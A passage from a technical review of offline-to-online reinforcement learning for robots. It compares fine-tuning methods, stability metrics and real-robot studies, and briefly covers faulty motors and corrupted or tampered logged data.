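The constraint hardly loosens in the first four minutes, and most of the change happens between minutes four and eleven. Without the multiplier, the best action would already be 0.43 at 12,500 steps. Because the example holds the critic fixed, the ramp only delays the jump to 1 by 11 minutes. The delay helps if the critic learns during that time whether an action of 1 is any good. The example also assumes that the state occurs in both the log and the live data. In a posture missing from the log, the imitation term affects the policy only through the network's generalisation.

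Each agent had a million offline updates, 500,000 live steps and five seeds. OPT is the method with a second critic.

| Tasks | Abrupt switch | OPT | Loss smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6) | 70.2 | 51.7 | 73.7 |
| AntMaze (4) | 46.4 | 69.3 | 83.3 |
| Adroit (4) | 58.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 |

The best evidence comes from AntMaze, where scores rose on all four datasets, though none of these came from the large mazes. On locomotion, the whole gain over an abrupt switch comes from the random Hopper data, where the score rose from 55.0 to 77.9 with a standard error of 16.7. On Adroit, nearly all of the gain comes from the door-opening task, where the score rose from 0.3 to 63.4.

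The AntMaze and Adroit results support a replay schedule as much as they support smoothing between objectives. Both phases of those experiments use SPOT, an offline algorithm that penalises actions unlikely under the logged data, so the form of the loss barely changes. The main change is that the batches shift gradually from all logged data to all live data, whereas the abrupt-switch agents used a merged buffer.

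All these scores come from the end of training, so they don't measure the early drop. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues measured the drop directly only in image classification, where the ramp greatly reduced the temporary loss of accuracy on old classes.

### Step counts and performance signals

Every schedule needs some knowledge that a team may not have before the robot starts.

| Method | What loosens the constraint | What the team must set beforehand |
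|---|---|---|
| PROTO | Live steps | Starting penalty, delay of the copy, length of the decay |
| PEX | The critic's values | Temperature of the choice |
| Jump-Start | Recent returns | Tolerance, size of each reduction in $h$ |
| AJS | Estimated return of the mixture | Episode length, number of episodes, typical start states |
| Loss smoothing | Live steps | Length of the ramp, relative size of the losses |

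Some of these settings need little tuning. PROTO's results barely changed when Li, Hu and colleagues halved or doubled $\tau$, or moved the end of the decay to between 1 and 1.25 million steps. The length of the ramp in loss smoothing matters more. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues tried four lengths and chose 50,000 steps for locomotion and Adroit and 250,000 for AntMaze, based on results from the benchmark tasks themselves. A team with one robot and no simulator can't choose the length this way, and on the warehouse robot the ramp would take 17 minutes at the shorter length and 83 at the longer.

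A schedule based only on step count keeps loosening the constraint even when the robot is falling over. Loosening it only when performance is good avoids this, but a noisy or inflated estimate can stall the schedule. A sensible compromise would be to loosen the constraint gradually with step count and pause whenever measured returns fall clearly below the pretrained level, though none of these studies tests that.

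### How much pessimism to carry over

The right amount of pessimism may depend on the task the robot meets after the switch to online learning. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* tests this with HiP3, which learns a simulator from the logged data. The simulator is an ensemble of networks that predict the next state and the reward, and the uncertainty $u$ is the largest standard deviation any network predicts. Similar methods usually maximise predicted reward minus $\lambda u$, which fixes one level of pessimism in advance. HiP3 treats predicted reward and $\exp(-u/1.5)$ as separate objectives and trains a pool of policies that balance them differently.

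The researchers selected two policies from each pool before running either on the online task, an optimistic one with the highest predicted return and a pessimistic one with the lowest uncertainty. They then trained each policy online for 100,000 steps using the same procedure. The altered online task had stronger gravity, more friction, added noise, a smaller reward for moving forward and a changed penalty for effort.

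| Log | Unchanged task: optimistic | Unchanged task: pessimistic | Altered task: optimistic | Altered task: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The proposed explanation is that pessimistic policies stay where the logged data is reliable, which helps when the task is unchanged, while optimistic policies explore more and therefore adapt better when it changes. The differences go in the same direction in all four settings, and most are large. But the 1.5-point difference on HalfCheetah "medium-replay" is a tie, and the table omits the spread of the results and the number of seeds. Elsewhere in the same work, single-policy runs on the altered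 HalfCheetah tasks had standard deviations of up to 15 points, so the 7.7-point gap on the unchanged task could also be due to chance.

The optimistic policies scored higher on the altered task than on the unchanged one in three of four settings, even though the alterations were meant to make it harder. This could be random variation between runs. The table omits the scores before fine-tuning, so a policy's higher final score may be due to a better starting point. And since gravity, friction, noise and rewards all changed together, it is impossible to tell from these results which change favours optimism.

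Four settings with two simulated bodies therefore support only the claim that the best level of pessimism can depend on the online task. They don't show that optimism is generally the right response to change, especially not for a robot that breaks when it falls. The result also may not carry over to CQL's penalty or to a minimum over critics, because pessimism here means avoiding states where a learned simulator is uncertain.

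HiP3 chooses between policies as it runs on the new task, rather than in advance. It tries each policy in the pool once, keeps the best five, and then selects one of them at every step with a contextual bandit, a rule that learns which policy gets more reward in each kind of state. Only the selected policy learns from that step. On 12 altered tasks, the pool averaged 77.3, against 64.0 for the same system with a single policy, and had the higher mean on every task.

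The bandit learns only from the immediate reward, so it could favour a lunge that gains speed now but ends in a fall two seconds later. The 100,000-step budget also excludes the live steps needed to rank the pool. Testing 100 policies for up to 500 steps each could take 50,000 steps, or nearly 17 minutes in which the warehouse robot would try every policy, good or bad. Ranking them by fitted Q evaluation instead needs no live steps, and on four altered tasks it lowered the average only from 82.1 to 78.4.

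## Measuring stability, and what the measurements show

Most comparisons in this field use scores from the end of training. A robot with a final score of 78 may have improved steadily, or it may have performed badly for the first ten minutes and then recovered. Several groups have therefore defined measures of the drop in performance. These measures don't always agree, and some can't distinguish a recovery from a collapse.

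### One run, several measures

Suppose that the pretrained policy scores 90, the logged runs average 70, and evaluations every 10,000 live steps give 60, 30, 80 and 105.

Wang and colleagues use relative degradation. If $p_0$ is the pretrained policy's score and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the returns during fine-tuning, it is

$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0},$$

which here is (30 − 90)/90, or −67%.

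Li and colleagues measure the drop from the better of the two starting points, $J^*_{\text{off}} = \max\{J(\pi_0), J(\pi_{\mathcal D})\}$. When the score falls below that level,

$$\text{stability} = \min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{plasticity} = \max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n).$$

Stability is 30 − 90 = −60 and plasticity is 105 − 30 = 75. Adding both to the starting level gives the best score of the run, 90 − 60 + 75 = 105. This holds for any curve because the other terms cancel, so the sum describes a run and is not a finding about how agents learn.

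*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports the minimum score and the recovery time for its HiP3 experiments. The minimum score here is 30. A run has recovered at the first evaluation after the drop where its score is back at the pretrained level. A score of 80 is below that level, so this run takes 40,000 steps to recover, or 13 minutes on the warehouse robot.

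Cumulative regret adds up every shortfall from the optimal score. If the optimum is 110, the shortfalls are 50, 80, 30 and 5, which total 165. A frozen policy would have fallen short by 20 each time, or 80 in total, so fine-tuning is 85 points behind so far. If the score stays at 105, six more evaluations will make up the loss. The optimum cancels out of this comparison, so the comparison also works for a real robot, whose best possible return nobody knows.

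Guo and colleagues use the normalised cumulative performance drop (NCD). With $R(t)$ as the score at evaluation $t$,

$$\text{NCD} = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\max\{R(0)-R(t),\,0\}}{R(0)}.$$

This run's NCD is (0 + 0.33 + 0.67 + 0.11 + 0)/5 = 0.22. Once a score reaches the starting level, raising it further lowers regret but not NCD.

Now suppose that the same four scores arrive in a different order, so that the policy improves first and then collapses.

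| Measure | 60, 30, 80, 105 | 105, 80, 60, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative degradation | −67% | −67% |
| Stability | −60 | −60 |
| Plasticity | 75 | 75 |
| Cumulative regret | 165 | 165 |
| NCD | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Recovery time | 40,000 steps | No recovery |
| Final score | 105 | 30 |

Only the last two rows show the collapse. The plasticity of 75 in the right-hand column looks like progress, but most of it is lost skill. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both the drop to the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 steps and the average success rate over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps. A late collapse lowers the final average, but a collapse and recovery between the two windows would go unnoticed.

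### Hidden drops and false alarms

Relative degradation and NCD divide by the pretrained score, so they give misleading results when that score is near zero. A 3-point fall counts as a 3% loss from a score of 90 but a 150% loss from a score of 2, and a fall from −1 to −3 counts as a 200% gain. Guo and colleagues' pretrained policies did score slightly below zero on several Adroit datasets.

Relative degradation also compares the fixed policy's average return, $p_0$, with the lowest single return the agent later gets while exploring. Suppose a frozen policy averages 90, with a standard deviation of 10 across episodes. The worst of 100 episodes will be about 65, a degradation of 28%, although the policy never changed. If a delivery scores either 1 or 0, one failure gives a degradation of 100%. A team can avoid such false alarms by averaging blocks of episodes and applying the same calculation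 to the frozen policy.

Stability is also hard to interpret when the logged data is better than the pretrained policy. On Adroit's door-opening task, every logged run in the experiments by Li and colleagues succeeds and the policy pretrained with ReBRAC never does, so its stability is −100 points before the first update. Because failed pretraining and failed fine-tuning can produce the same score, comparing with the pretrained policy alone gives a clearer measure of what fine-tuning did.

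Averaging over seeds can hide drops that happen at different times. Suppose ten runs start at 90 and each falls to 30 for one evaluation, at a different time from the others. Their average curve never goes below 84, while the average of their minimum scores is 30. Infrequent evaluation can also hide drops. Some HiP3 runs regained their starting score within 6,000 steps, so evaluations every 10,000 steps could have missed the drop. Supporting a claim of no initial drop, like the one for RO2O, requires frequent evaluations and the minimum score of every run.

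### Near-expert policies

Fine-tuning a near-expert policy is a severe test of stability because the policy has little room to improve and can lose much of its performance. Wang and colleagues pretrained such policies on D4RL's expert data for two environments, then fine-tuned them with PEX, PROTO and a ten-critic ensemble that switches from CQL to SAC. They ran each method 15 times with the hyperparameters from its original paper. Every method's performance fell in at least one environment, and none fully prevented severe drops.

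These methods protect the old policy in very different ways, so a flaw in one of them doesn't fully explain the result. PEX and PROTO may have been at some disadvantage because both started from InAC policies, whereas PEX normally starts from IQL.

In a second test, they pretrained agents with InAC on datasets of three quality levels, then switched to plain SAC. In two of the three environments, every agent's performance fell to a near-random level before recovering. On HalfCheetah, the better policies fell further. All the agents eventually outperformed SAC trained from scratch.

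Wang and colleagues conclude that drops tend to be worse when the initial policy is better. This is partly because a better policy has more points to lose. An agent that falls from 100 to 0 loses more points than one that falls from 50 to 0, even though both lose their whole score. The main evidence that a better initial policy makes the drop worse in any other sense therefore comes from HalfCheetah.

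Continuing to train with an offline algorithm avoided most of the performance loss. InAC, IQL and AWAC largely maintained their performance, though IQL did so less reliably. InAC generally did best of the three, since it also improved the most. All three learned slowly, and SAC finished far ahead of them in a couple of environments.

### Why the ensembles often blocked learning

Wang and colleagues report in their main text that ensembles could prevent the drop but often prevented learning as well. Their supplement supports the point about learning much better than the point about the drop. In the HalfCheetah and Walker2d runs it covers, ten critics, with the lowest estimate as the target, started with values far too low. Those values then changed more and took longer to settle than those of smaller ensembles. The critics probably needed many early updates to correct the general level of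 their values before they could guide the policy well.

A second version used the median estimate instead of the minimum, with 1, 3, 5 or 10 critics. The median has no built-in pessimism, and the values stayed in a reasonable range. Learning became steadily faster as the ensemble grew, but the drop didn't shrink.

Excessive pessimism explains the slow learning, but removing it does not prevent the drop in performance. On Hopper, taking the minimum over a larger ensemble raised the lowest score, but performance still dropped.

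### Small drops and large gains

The HiP3 results on unchanged tasks show why drop size alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. The published drops have no stated unit, but points on the D4RL scale are the most natural reading.

| Log | HiP3, drop | Cal-QL, drop | HiP3, final score | Cal-QL, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 1.2 | 2.1 | 82.6 | 15.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 1.4 | 4.8 | 89.6 | 47.8 |
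| Hopper, random | 12.1 | 4.2 | 105.7 | 12.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 16.7 | 2.6 | 103.4 | 95.1 |
| Average | 7.9 | 3.4 | 95.3 | 42.8 |

Cal-QL's smaller average drop comes entirely from Hopper. On the random Hopper data, a low starting score also limited how far it could drop. Cal-QL started that task at 7.3 in the runs by Guo and colleagues, and if it started at a similar level here, it lost more than half its score when it dropped 4.2 points. HiP3's minimum of 14.5 implies a starting score of about 27, so it lost about 45%.

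On the altered tasks, HiP3 and Cal-QL had almost equal average drops of 12.7 and 13.4 points. MOPO followed by MBPO, an older model-based combination, dropped by 16.3 points on these tasks and 9.5 on the unchanged ones.

HiP3's drops were also short. All 24 of its runs (three seeds in each of eight settings) recovered within 38,000 steps, and 18 recovered within 20,000. Median recovery times across the settings ranged from 7,000 to 11,000 steps for HalfCheetah and from 17,000 to 26,000 for Hopper.

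The analysis leaves out Walker2d, where a failed recovery seems most likely. On the random Walker2d data, HiP3's final score averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 26.0. The paper advises keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off across their 63 settings. Where the pretrained policy was stronger than the log, plain fine-tuning fell 35 points below the starting level within 50,000 steps. With a 5,000-step warm-up, the drop was still 33 points. Keeping the offline algorithm's restrictions and replaying the log reduced it to 7 points. After 500,000 steps, however, the best score with this approach was only 27 points above the starting level, compared with 43 for plain fine-tuning and 47 with the warm-up. The warm-up test used one update per step, so the result doesn't cover the complete WSRL method.

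Where the policy and the log were about equal, their average stability is −8 points after 50,000 steps and −4 after 500,000. These averages should be compared with care, because a run's minimum can't rise as the run gets longer, so the two figures probably cover different runs or evaluation points.

*Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) reports that on simulated robot-arm tasks, FQL's success rate fell to about 35% before improving. DPPO and ReinFlow, which learn only from the current policy's data, had smooth learning curves but made little progress on the harder tasks within the training budget.

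*SMAC* (2026), which presents an offline method designed for smooth transfer, compares these drops with the scores of policies made by blending the pretrained and fine-tuned network weights in different proportions. Fine-tuning with SAC had begun with a drop when the blends scored poorly, but not when scores rose steadily from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. This test could help a team understand a drop afterwards, but not predict one, because it requires the fine-tuned policy.

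### LAROO and the very large errors

Guo and colleagues designed LAROO to limit the influence of the extreme critic errors they had found. It replaces the squared loss with

$$D_b(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{|x|}{b}\right) + \frac{|x|}{b} - 1,$$

where $x$ is the TD error and the algorithm estimates the scale $b$ from each batch. Small errors have a nearly quadratic loss, while the loss for large errors grows only in proportion to their size. With $b = 10$, an error of 300 has a gradient 1.6 times as large as an error of 10, instead of 30 times.

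LAROO also keeps five critics, uses the lower value from two randomly chosen critics to compute its target, and makes five critic updates per live step. Half of each batch comes from the log. For locomotion, it pretrains with TD3+BC and continues with TD3.

The main comparison covers 15 locomotion datasets with five seeds and 100,000 online steps. SO2 adds noise to the value targets and updates the critics more often, and BOORL guides fine-tuning with a Bayesian approach.

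| Method | Average gain | Datasets with a final score below the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| PEX | 4.6 | 6 |
| Cal-QL | 5.4 | 3 |
| SO2 | 17.9 | 3 |
| ENOTO | 23.2 | 3 |
| BOORL | 23.7 | 4 |
| LAROO | 37.0 | 0 |

Cal-QL's three losses were all on random data. Nearly all the other losses were on "expert" or "medium-expert" data, which agrees with the tests on near-expert policies. ENOTO, for example, fell from 111.3 to 85.6 on Hopper "expert".

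The average gain favours methods that do well from poor starting points. The three random datasets account for 43% of LAROO's total gain. LAROO gained about 8 points on average on the three expert datasets.

Scores from before and after training can also miss instability during the run. On Walker2d "medium-expert", SO2's score rose from 109.7 to 110.8, but its NCD of 0.098 was the worst of the 18 that Guo and colleagues report. Its shortfall averaged about 11 points over the run.

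Cal-QL had a lower NCD than LAROO on two of three Walker2d datasets. On the "medium" dataset, Cal-QL's NCD was 0.010 and LAROO's was 0.020. An NCD of 0.020 over 100,000 steps is equivalent to losing the entire pretrained score for 2,000 steps, or 40 seconds on the warehouse robot. But Cal-QL gained only 3 points on average across the three datasets, while LAROO gained 34.

Much of LAROO's lead comes from its ensemble and extra updates. On nine locomotion datasets, Cal-QL averaged 84.2 and LAROO 108.6. With one critic and one update per step, LAROO averaged 94.0. Putting only LAROO's new loss into Cal-QL raised Cal-QL's average by about 6 points, to 90.5.

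LAROO's average gain on five AntMaze datasets was 21 points, compared with 15 for Cal-QL. On the large "play" maze, though, the Huber loss, a standard way to limit large errors, scored higher than LAROO's own loss (66.5 versus 55.8). At least one supporting table also appears to contain a copying error, since its scores for an asymmetric version of the loss are identical to those from a test of batch normalisation.

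### When other groups rerun the methods

*CORL* (2022) is a library with single-file implementations of ten offline and six offline-to-online algorithms. Its benchmark runs on D4RL closely matched the original results where these existed, and sometimes exceeded them. That is good evidence that the published scores are reproducible, but it doesn't establish that the runs were stable. The training logs are also public, so other researchers can look for drops in performance without repeating the training.

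*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* reports that fine-tuning IQL lowered performance in most of the locomotion environments, whereas earlier studies had found improvements. Run length may explain part of this conflict, since the Hopper agent that ended above its starting level did so only in the extended run of a million steps.

Two sets of reruns can also be compared directly, because Guo and colleagues and the HiP3 researchers both tested Cal-QL and PEX on 12 of the same datasets, with a million offline updates and 100,000 live steps. The table includes some of the largest differences between their PEX results.

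| Log | Cal-QL, Guo and colleagues' runs | Cal-QL, HiP3 researchers' runs | PEX, Guo and colleagues' runs | PEX, HiP3 researchers' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 92.8 | 95.1 | 87.5 | 36.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 83.7 | 83.1 | 42.5 | 72.0 |
| Walker2d, random | 1.6 | 1.6 | 37.0 | 9.8 |

Across all 12 datasets, the two Cal-QL scores differ by 2.7 points on average, even though one group used the official code and the other used *CORL*. The two PEX scores differ by 19 points on average, although both groups report using the official code. A new method's lead over PEX could therefore depend heavily on how its authors ran PEX.

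### Checking a claim of stability

A team can check a claim with the following protocol.

1. **Count the seeds.** If one run in ten collapses, a test with five seeds has a 59% chance of missing the problem, and a test with 15 seeds has a 21% chance. Even HiP3's 24 recoveries in 24 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, assuming that all the settings carry the same risk.
2. **Check the evaluation interval.** It should be much shorter than the shortest drop that matters. In a simulator, evaluating every 1,000 steps is reasonable. On the warehouse robot, one delivery takes about 5,000 steps, so even HiP3's slowest recovery would span fewer than eight deliveries. A success rate averaged over 20 deliveries would blur such a drop, and the team should also track falls and walking speed.
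3. **Find the worst run.** The results should include each run's minimum score and recovery time, and the number of runs that never recovered. The minimum of the average curve is not a substitute.
4. **Ask about the tuning budget.** Wang and colleagues chose their offline settings with five seeds, then used 15 new seeds for the fine-tuning results. Most of their online settings were defaults. If researchers instead tried many online settings in the simulator, their result doesn't show that the method will be stable on the first attempt with a real robot.
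5. **Examine the baselines.** The comparison should include the frozen policy and continued training with the offline algorithm. All methods should start from the same pretrained policy where possible. On Hopper "expert", for example, PEX started at 65.7 and LAROO at 109.2, so their final scores reflect more than fine-tuning. Baseline scores should also be close to those that other groups have obtained.

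## Robots, changed environments and corrupted logs

Researchers can repeat a simulated run 15 times and let the agent fail any number of times. On a physical robot, they might train only once per task, test each checkpoint on 10 or 20 attempts, and keep a person nearby to prevent accidents. Researchers therefore learn less about performance drops from robot studies than from simulations, although conditions in robot studies are closer to those in a warehouse.

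### Fine-tuning on physical robots

Much recent robot work starts from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) pretrain such a policy and a critic with Cal-QL on 50 demonstrations per task. The policy then makes some live attempts, and the algorithm trains on these and the demonstrations before full online learning begins. They call this stage a warm-up, but unlike WSRL's, it updates both the critic and the policy.

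During fine-tuning, the policy proposes 20 actions for each state drawn from its own live attempts. If the critic scores the stored action below the proposals' average score, the policy trains towards the better proposals. Otherwise, it trains towards the stored action.

Online training for 20 to 40 minutes raised a robot arm's average success rate on six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer, from 48.3% to 98.3%. Five of the tasks ended at 100%. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded but did not correct the robot's movements.

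These scores come only from the start and end of training. In simulation, performance fell immediately without the warm-up, but there is no such comparison or learning curve for the real arm. The number of test attempts is not reported either. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per task. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

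Two other studies tested their robots during training. *SmoothRL* (Gao, Nong and colleagues, 2026) freezes a VLA policy and trains a small network that makes limited corrections to its actions. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the VLA policy itself with RAPolicy, a method that, like IQL, builds TD targets only from recorded actions.

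| Method | Tasks | Live training | Average success, before and after | Test attempts per task | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCE | 6 | 20–40 minutes per task | 48% → 98% | Not reported | None |
| SmoothRL | 3 | 250 episodes per task | 26% → 89% | 10–18 | Yes, number not reported |
| RAPolicy, one task at a time | 4 | 1–2 hours per task | 8% → 86% | 20 | Yes, plotted over time |
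| RAPolicy, one policy for all tasks | 5 | 2 hours in total | 52% → 88% | 10 | Yes, plotted over time |

SmoothRL's intermediate tests include one apparent drop. These are the numbers of successful attempts:

| Task | Before | 150 episodes | 200 episodes | 250 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing an object into a bin | 7 of 18 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Capping a pen | 1 of 12 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Cutting open a box | 3 of 10 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

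Gao and colleagues attribute the dip in box opening to exploration, but it could be chance. If the true success rate had stayed at 30%, the robot would have succeeded at most twice in ten attempts 38% of the time. The evidence is stronger that the robot made no visible progress for 150 episodes and then improved quickly. A team that stopped at episode 150 would have concluded that fine-tuning didn't work. Gao and colleagues could also have missed a short drop before then because of when they tested the robot.

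RAPolicy's single-task runs are a weak test of forgetting because the policies started with success rates of 0 to 15% and had little performance to lose. The shared policy is a better test because it began with 9 and 10 successes out of 10 on two easy tasks. After two hours, it succeeded in all 10 attempts at both. On the two block-stacking tasks combined, it improved from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 15.

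An experiment on plugging in a charger supports RAPolicy's choice of targets. When the targets used recorded actions, the policy reached 100% success within 30 minutes. When they used actions from the current policy, success was 10% after 40 minutes and about 40% after two hours. Each update took more than three times as long with the current policy's actions, but two hours at a third of the speed is equivalent to about 40 minutes at full speed, so computing time probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

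Training times vary widely across robot studies. According to *VLA-Precision* (2026), an earlier method, RL-100, needed an average of 12.1 hours of robot time per task.

### How human help affects the results

An operator who takes over before the robot drops a parcel prevents a failure and also adds a good example to the training data. Results obtained with such help therefore reflect both the robot and its operator. In the SmoothRL runs, operators stepped in partly to keep successes and failures balanced, so the success rate during training would be hard to interpret. In RAPolicy's training curves, an episode counts as a success only if nobody intervened, which avoids part of this problem.

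Another measure is the share of time that people control the robot. On a phone-assembly task in *ALOE* (2026), it fell from 81.2% of recorded frames at first to 6.0% by the end. Counting rescued attempts as successes would have hidden most of that progress.

Software can take over some of the operator's work. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict failures a few steps ahead, such as a fragile object hitting a wall. When the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy chooses the action. This reduced failures that would need human help by an average of 73.1% over 50 training episodes on each of three robot-arm tasks.

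The protection didn't make learning faster. The average return rose by 11.3% with it and by 15.0% without it (the latter calculated from the published returns). The protection also required 30 to 60 minutes of human demonstrations per task, including deliberate failures. It would usually still be worthwhile for a warehouse robot that might damage parcels.

### When logged transitions become wrong

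When only the policy changes, the log may contain too few useful transitions, but each recorded next state still comes from the right distribution. If a motor wears down, the same command in the same posture has different effects, so the recorded next states become wrong.

Write $T_{\text{old}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ for the transition probabilities before and after the change, and $V(s')$ for the correct value of the next state now. Even with a perfect $V$, the average TD target from old transitions is wrong by

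$$\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{old}}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{new}}}[V(s')]\Big).$$

Collecting more old data doesn't reduce this error. Suppose a hard push-off used to make the robot fall 2% of the time and now does so 40% of the time. A safe landing is worth 60 and a fall is worth −50. Without discounting, the expected value of the push-off has dropped from 57.8 to 16. A critic trained on equal numbers of old and new examples learns a value of 36.9. If a cautious step is worth 30, the robot will choose the push-off, and it will keep choosing it as long as old examples make up more than about a third of the data for that action.

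Replay methods that favour relevant data don't necessarily help. Balanced replay compares logged and live state-action pairs, and ARB checks whether the current policy would take the recorded actions. Neither uses the next state, so both can give high priority to a hard push-off from a familiar posture even though its recorded outcome is out of date. The log's average return is also an unreliable guide to whether to keep replaying it, because the old controller achieved that return with a healthy motor.

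To check for such a change during warm-up, a team can train a model on the log to predict the next state, then compare its errors on held-out logged transitions with its errors on live ones. The comparison should include only live state-action pairs that closely resemble logged ones, because the model can make large errors on unfamiliar pairs even if the dynamics haven't changed.

Simulator data can help early in online fine-tuning even if it is slightly wrong. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real-world runs in which policies were pretrained in simulators and then fine-tuned with SAC on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. Every policy faced changed dynamics because simulators are imperfect. In one set of experiments, half of each batch came from the simulator at first,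 and this share fell to zero over five episodes. Learning was faster and more stable than with a warm-up alone. The simulator data kept the critic from changing too abruptly, and phasing it out removed its long-term bias.

Without simulator data, a warm-up prevented a clear drop in performance on the four-legged robot and the car, while the arm learned well without one. All three robots improved when the actor had a lower learning rate than the critic and was updated once for every 20 critic updates. When the actor and critic shared a learning rate and were updated equally often, the robots failed to improve even after a warm-up.

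As and colleagues explain this with an approximate bound. If each critic update shrinks the critic's error $e$ to at most a fraction $c$ of its previous size, then after $M$ critic updates the resulting error in the actor's next step is at most proportional to

$$\eta\,c^M e,$$

where $\eta$ is the actor's learning rate. With $c = 0.9$, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 leave 12%. The robot experiments changed the learning rate and the update frequency together, so they don't separate the two effects.

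### Practising with faulty motors

A team that expects motor faults can include them in fine-tuning. Suppose a motor delivers only 70% of the torque the policy commands. If the robot needs 60% of the motor's maximum torque, the policy has to command 86%. A log from a robot with working motors contains no evidence that this compensation works, and a penalty for departing from logged actions discourages it. State smoothing doesn't solve the problem either, because the sensor readings are correct.

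Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, tested this idea on three simulated robots:

1. Pretrain a policy with TD3+BC on D4RL's expert data.
2. Search for faults that most reduce the pretrained policy's return. Each fault scales every motor's command up or down by at most 30%, or 50% for the Ant robot.
3. Fine-tune with plain TD3 for a million steps, applying these faults with probability $q$.
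4. Store the action that the policy intended, together with the reward and next state that followed from the faulty one.

The last step lets the policy learn which commands work despite the fault. The table shows D4RL scores without faults and under newly generated adversarial faults.

| Training | Hopper, normal | Hopper, faulty | HalfCheetah, normal | HalfCheetah, faulty | Ant, normal | Ant, faulty |
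|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 | 13.7 | 96.6 | 12.1 | 119.9 | −21.0 |
| Fine-tuned without faults | 88.5 | 16.7 | 92.7 | 41.0 | 127.7 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned with random faults | 102.5 | 57.4 | 93.7 | 51.7 | 134.2 | 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial faults | 84.3 | 83.5 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 130.0 | 91.6 |
| Adversarial faults, no pretraining | 80.9 | 57.0 | 34.2 | 27.6 | 34.4 | 24.0 |

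Fine-tuning with adversarial faults gave the best protection against such faults on all three robots. On Hopper, the score in normal conditions fell by 27 points, but it also fell by 23 after fine-tuning without faults, so most of the loss probably comes from fine-tuning a near-expert policy at all. Fine-tuning with random faults may be the better choice for ordinary wear. Policies fine-tuned this way scored highest under random faults on all three robots, and they scored higher in normal conditions than policies fine-tuned with adversarial faults.

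Ayabe and colleagues also tried changing $q$ during training. A linear curriculum raises it at a constant rate. An adaptive curriculum changes it by

$$\Delta q = \eta\,(\bar R_n - \bar R_{n-1}),$$

where $\bar R_n$ is a smoothed test score and $\eta$ here sets how strongly $q$ responds. Faults become more common as the policy improves and rarer when it gets worse. The changes add up, so apart from the limits at 0 and 1, $q$ equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the total improvement so far.

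After three million steps, the two curricula scored within 3 points of each other under adversarial faults, and the adaptive one scored between 4 and 21 points higher in normal conditions. However, its Hopper score in normal conditions fell from 100.2 after one million steps to 75.0 after two million, then rose to 97.5 after three million.

The effects of replaying clean data varied by robot. On HalfCheetah and Ant, putting some of the log into the buffer affected learning speed and final scores, though shares above 10% differed little. On Hopper, less logged data worked better. Keeping the imitation penalty slowed improvement on all three robots.

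These faults stay constant within an episode and only scale the commands. They don't include delays or a motor that has reached its torque limit. In the earlier example, a robot that needs 80% of the maximum torque would have to command 114%, so no policy could fully compensate.

### When the log itself is corrupted

Faulty sensors, labelling mistakes or deliberate tampering can corrupt logged data even if the environment hasn't changed. *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL* (Yu, Kang and Zhang, 2024) showed in four environments that tampering with logged rewards can leave offline performance intact but cause a significant drop during online fine-tuning. The attack needed only a small budget and worked without full access to the victim's model.

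Testing the frozen policy offline or inspecting its behaviour can miss this damage, because both show only what the policy does. The critic's values for other actions don't affect that behaviour until the actor starts to follow them online.

Corrupted data can also do damage that goes unnoticed until the policy explores. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that corrupted data gave the policy's action distribution heavier tails, so the policy assigned too much probability to poor actions. Offline evaluation may miss this because it normally uses only the most likely action, whereas online learning samples from the whole distribution. If a policy has a 1% chance of sampling a harmful action at each step, it has a 99.3% chance of sampling at least one in 500 steps, which take the warehouse robot ten seconds.

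Their method, RPEX, modifies how PEX chooses between the frozen policy's action and the learning policy's. It adds a term proportional to

$$\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

to each action's weight, with limits on extreme values. An unlikely action with a below-average value gets a large penalty. RPEX improved performance by about 13.6% over PEX on corrupted D4RL data, but it still relies on the critic to recognise poor actions, which tampered rewards could prevent.

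### Testing the switch itself

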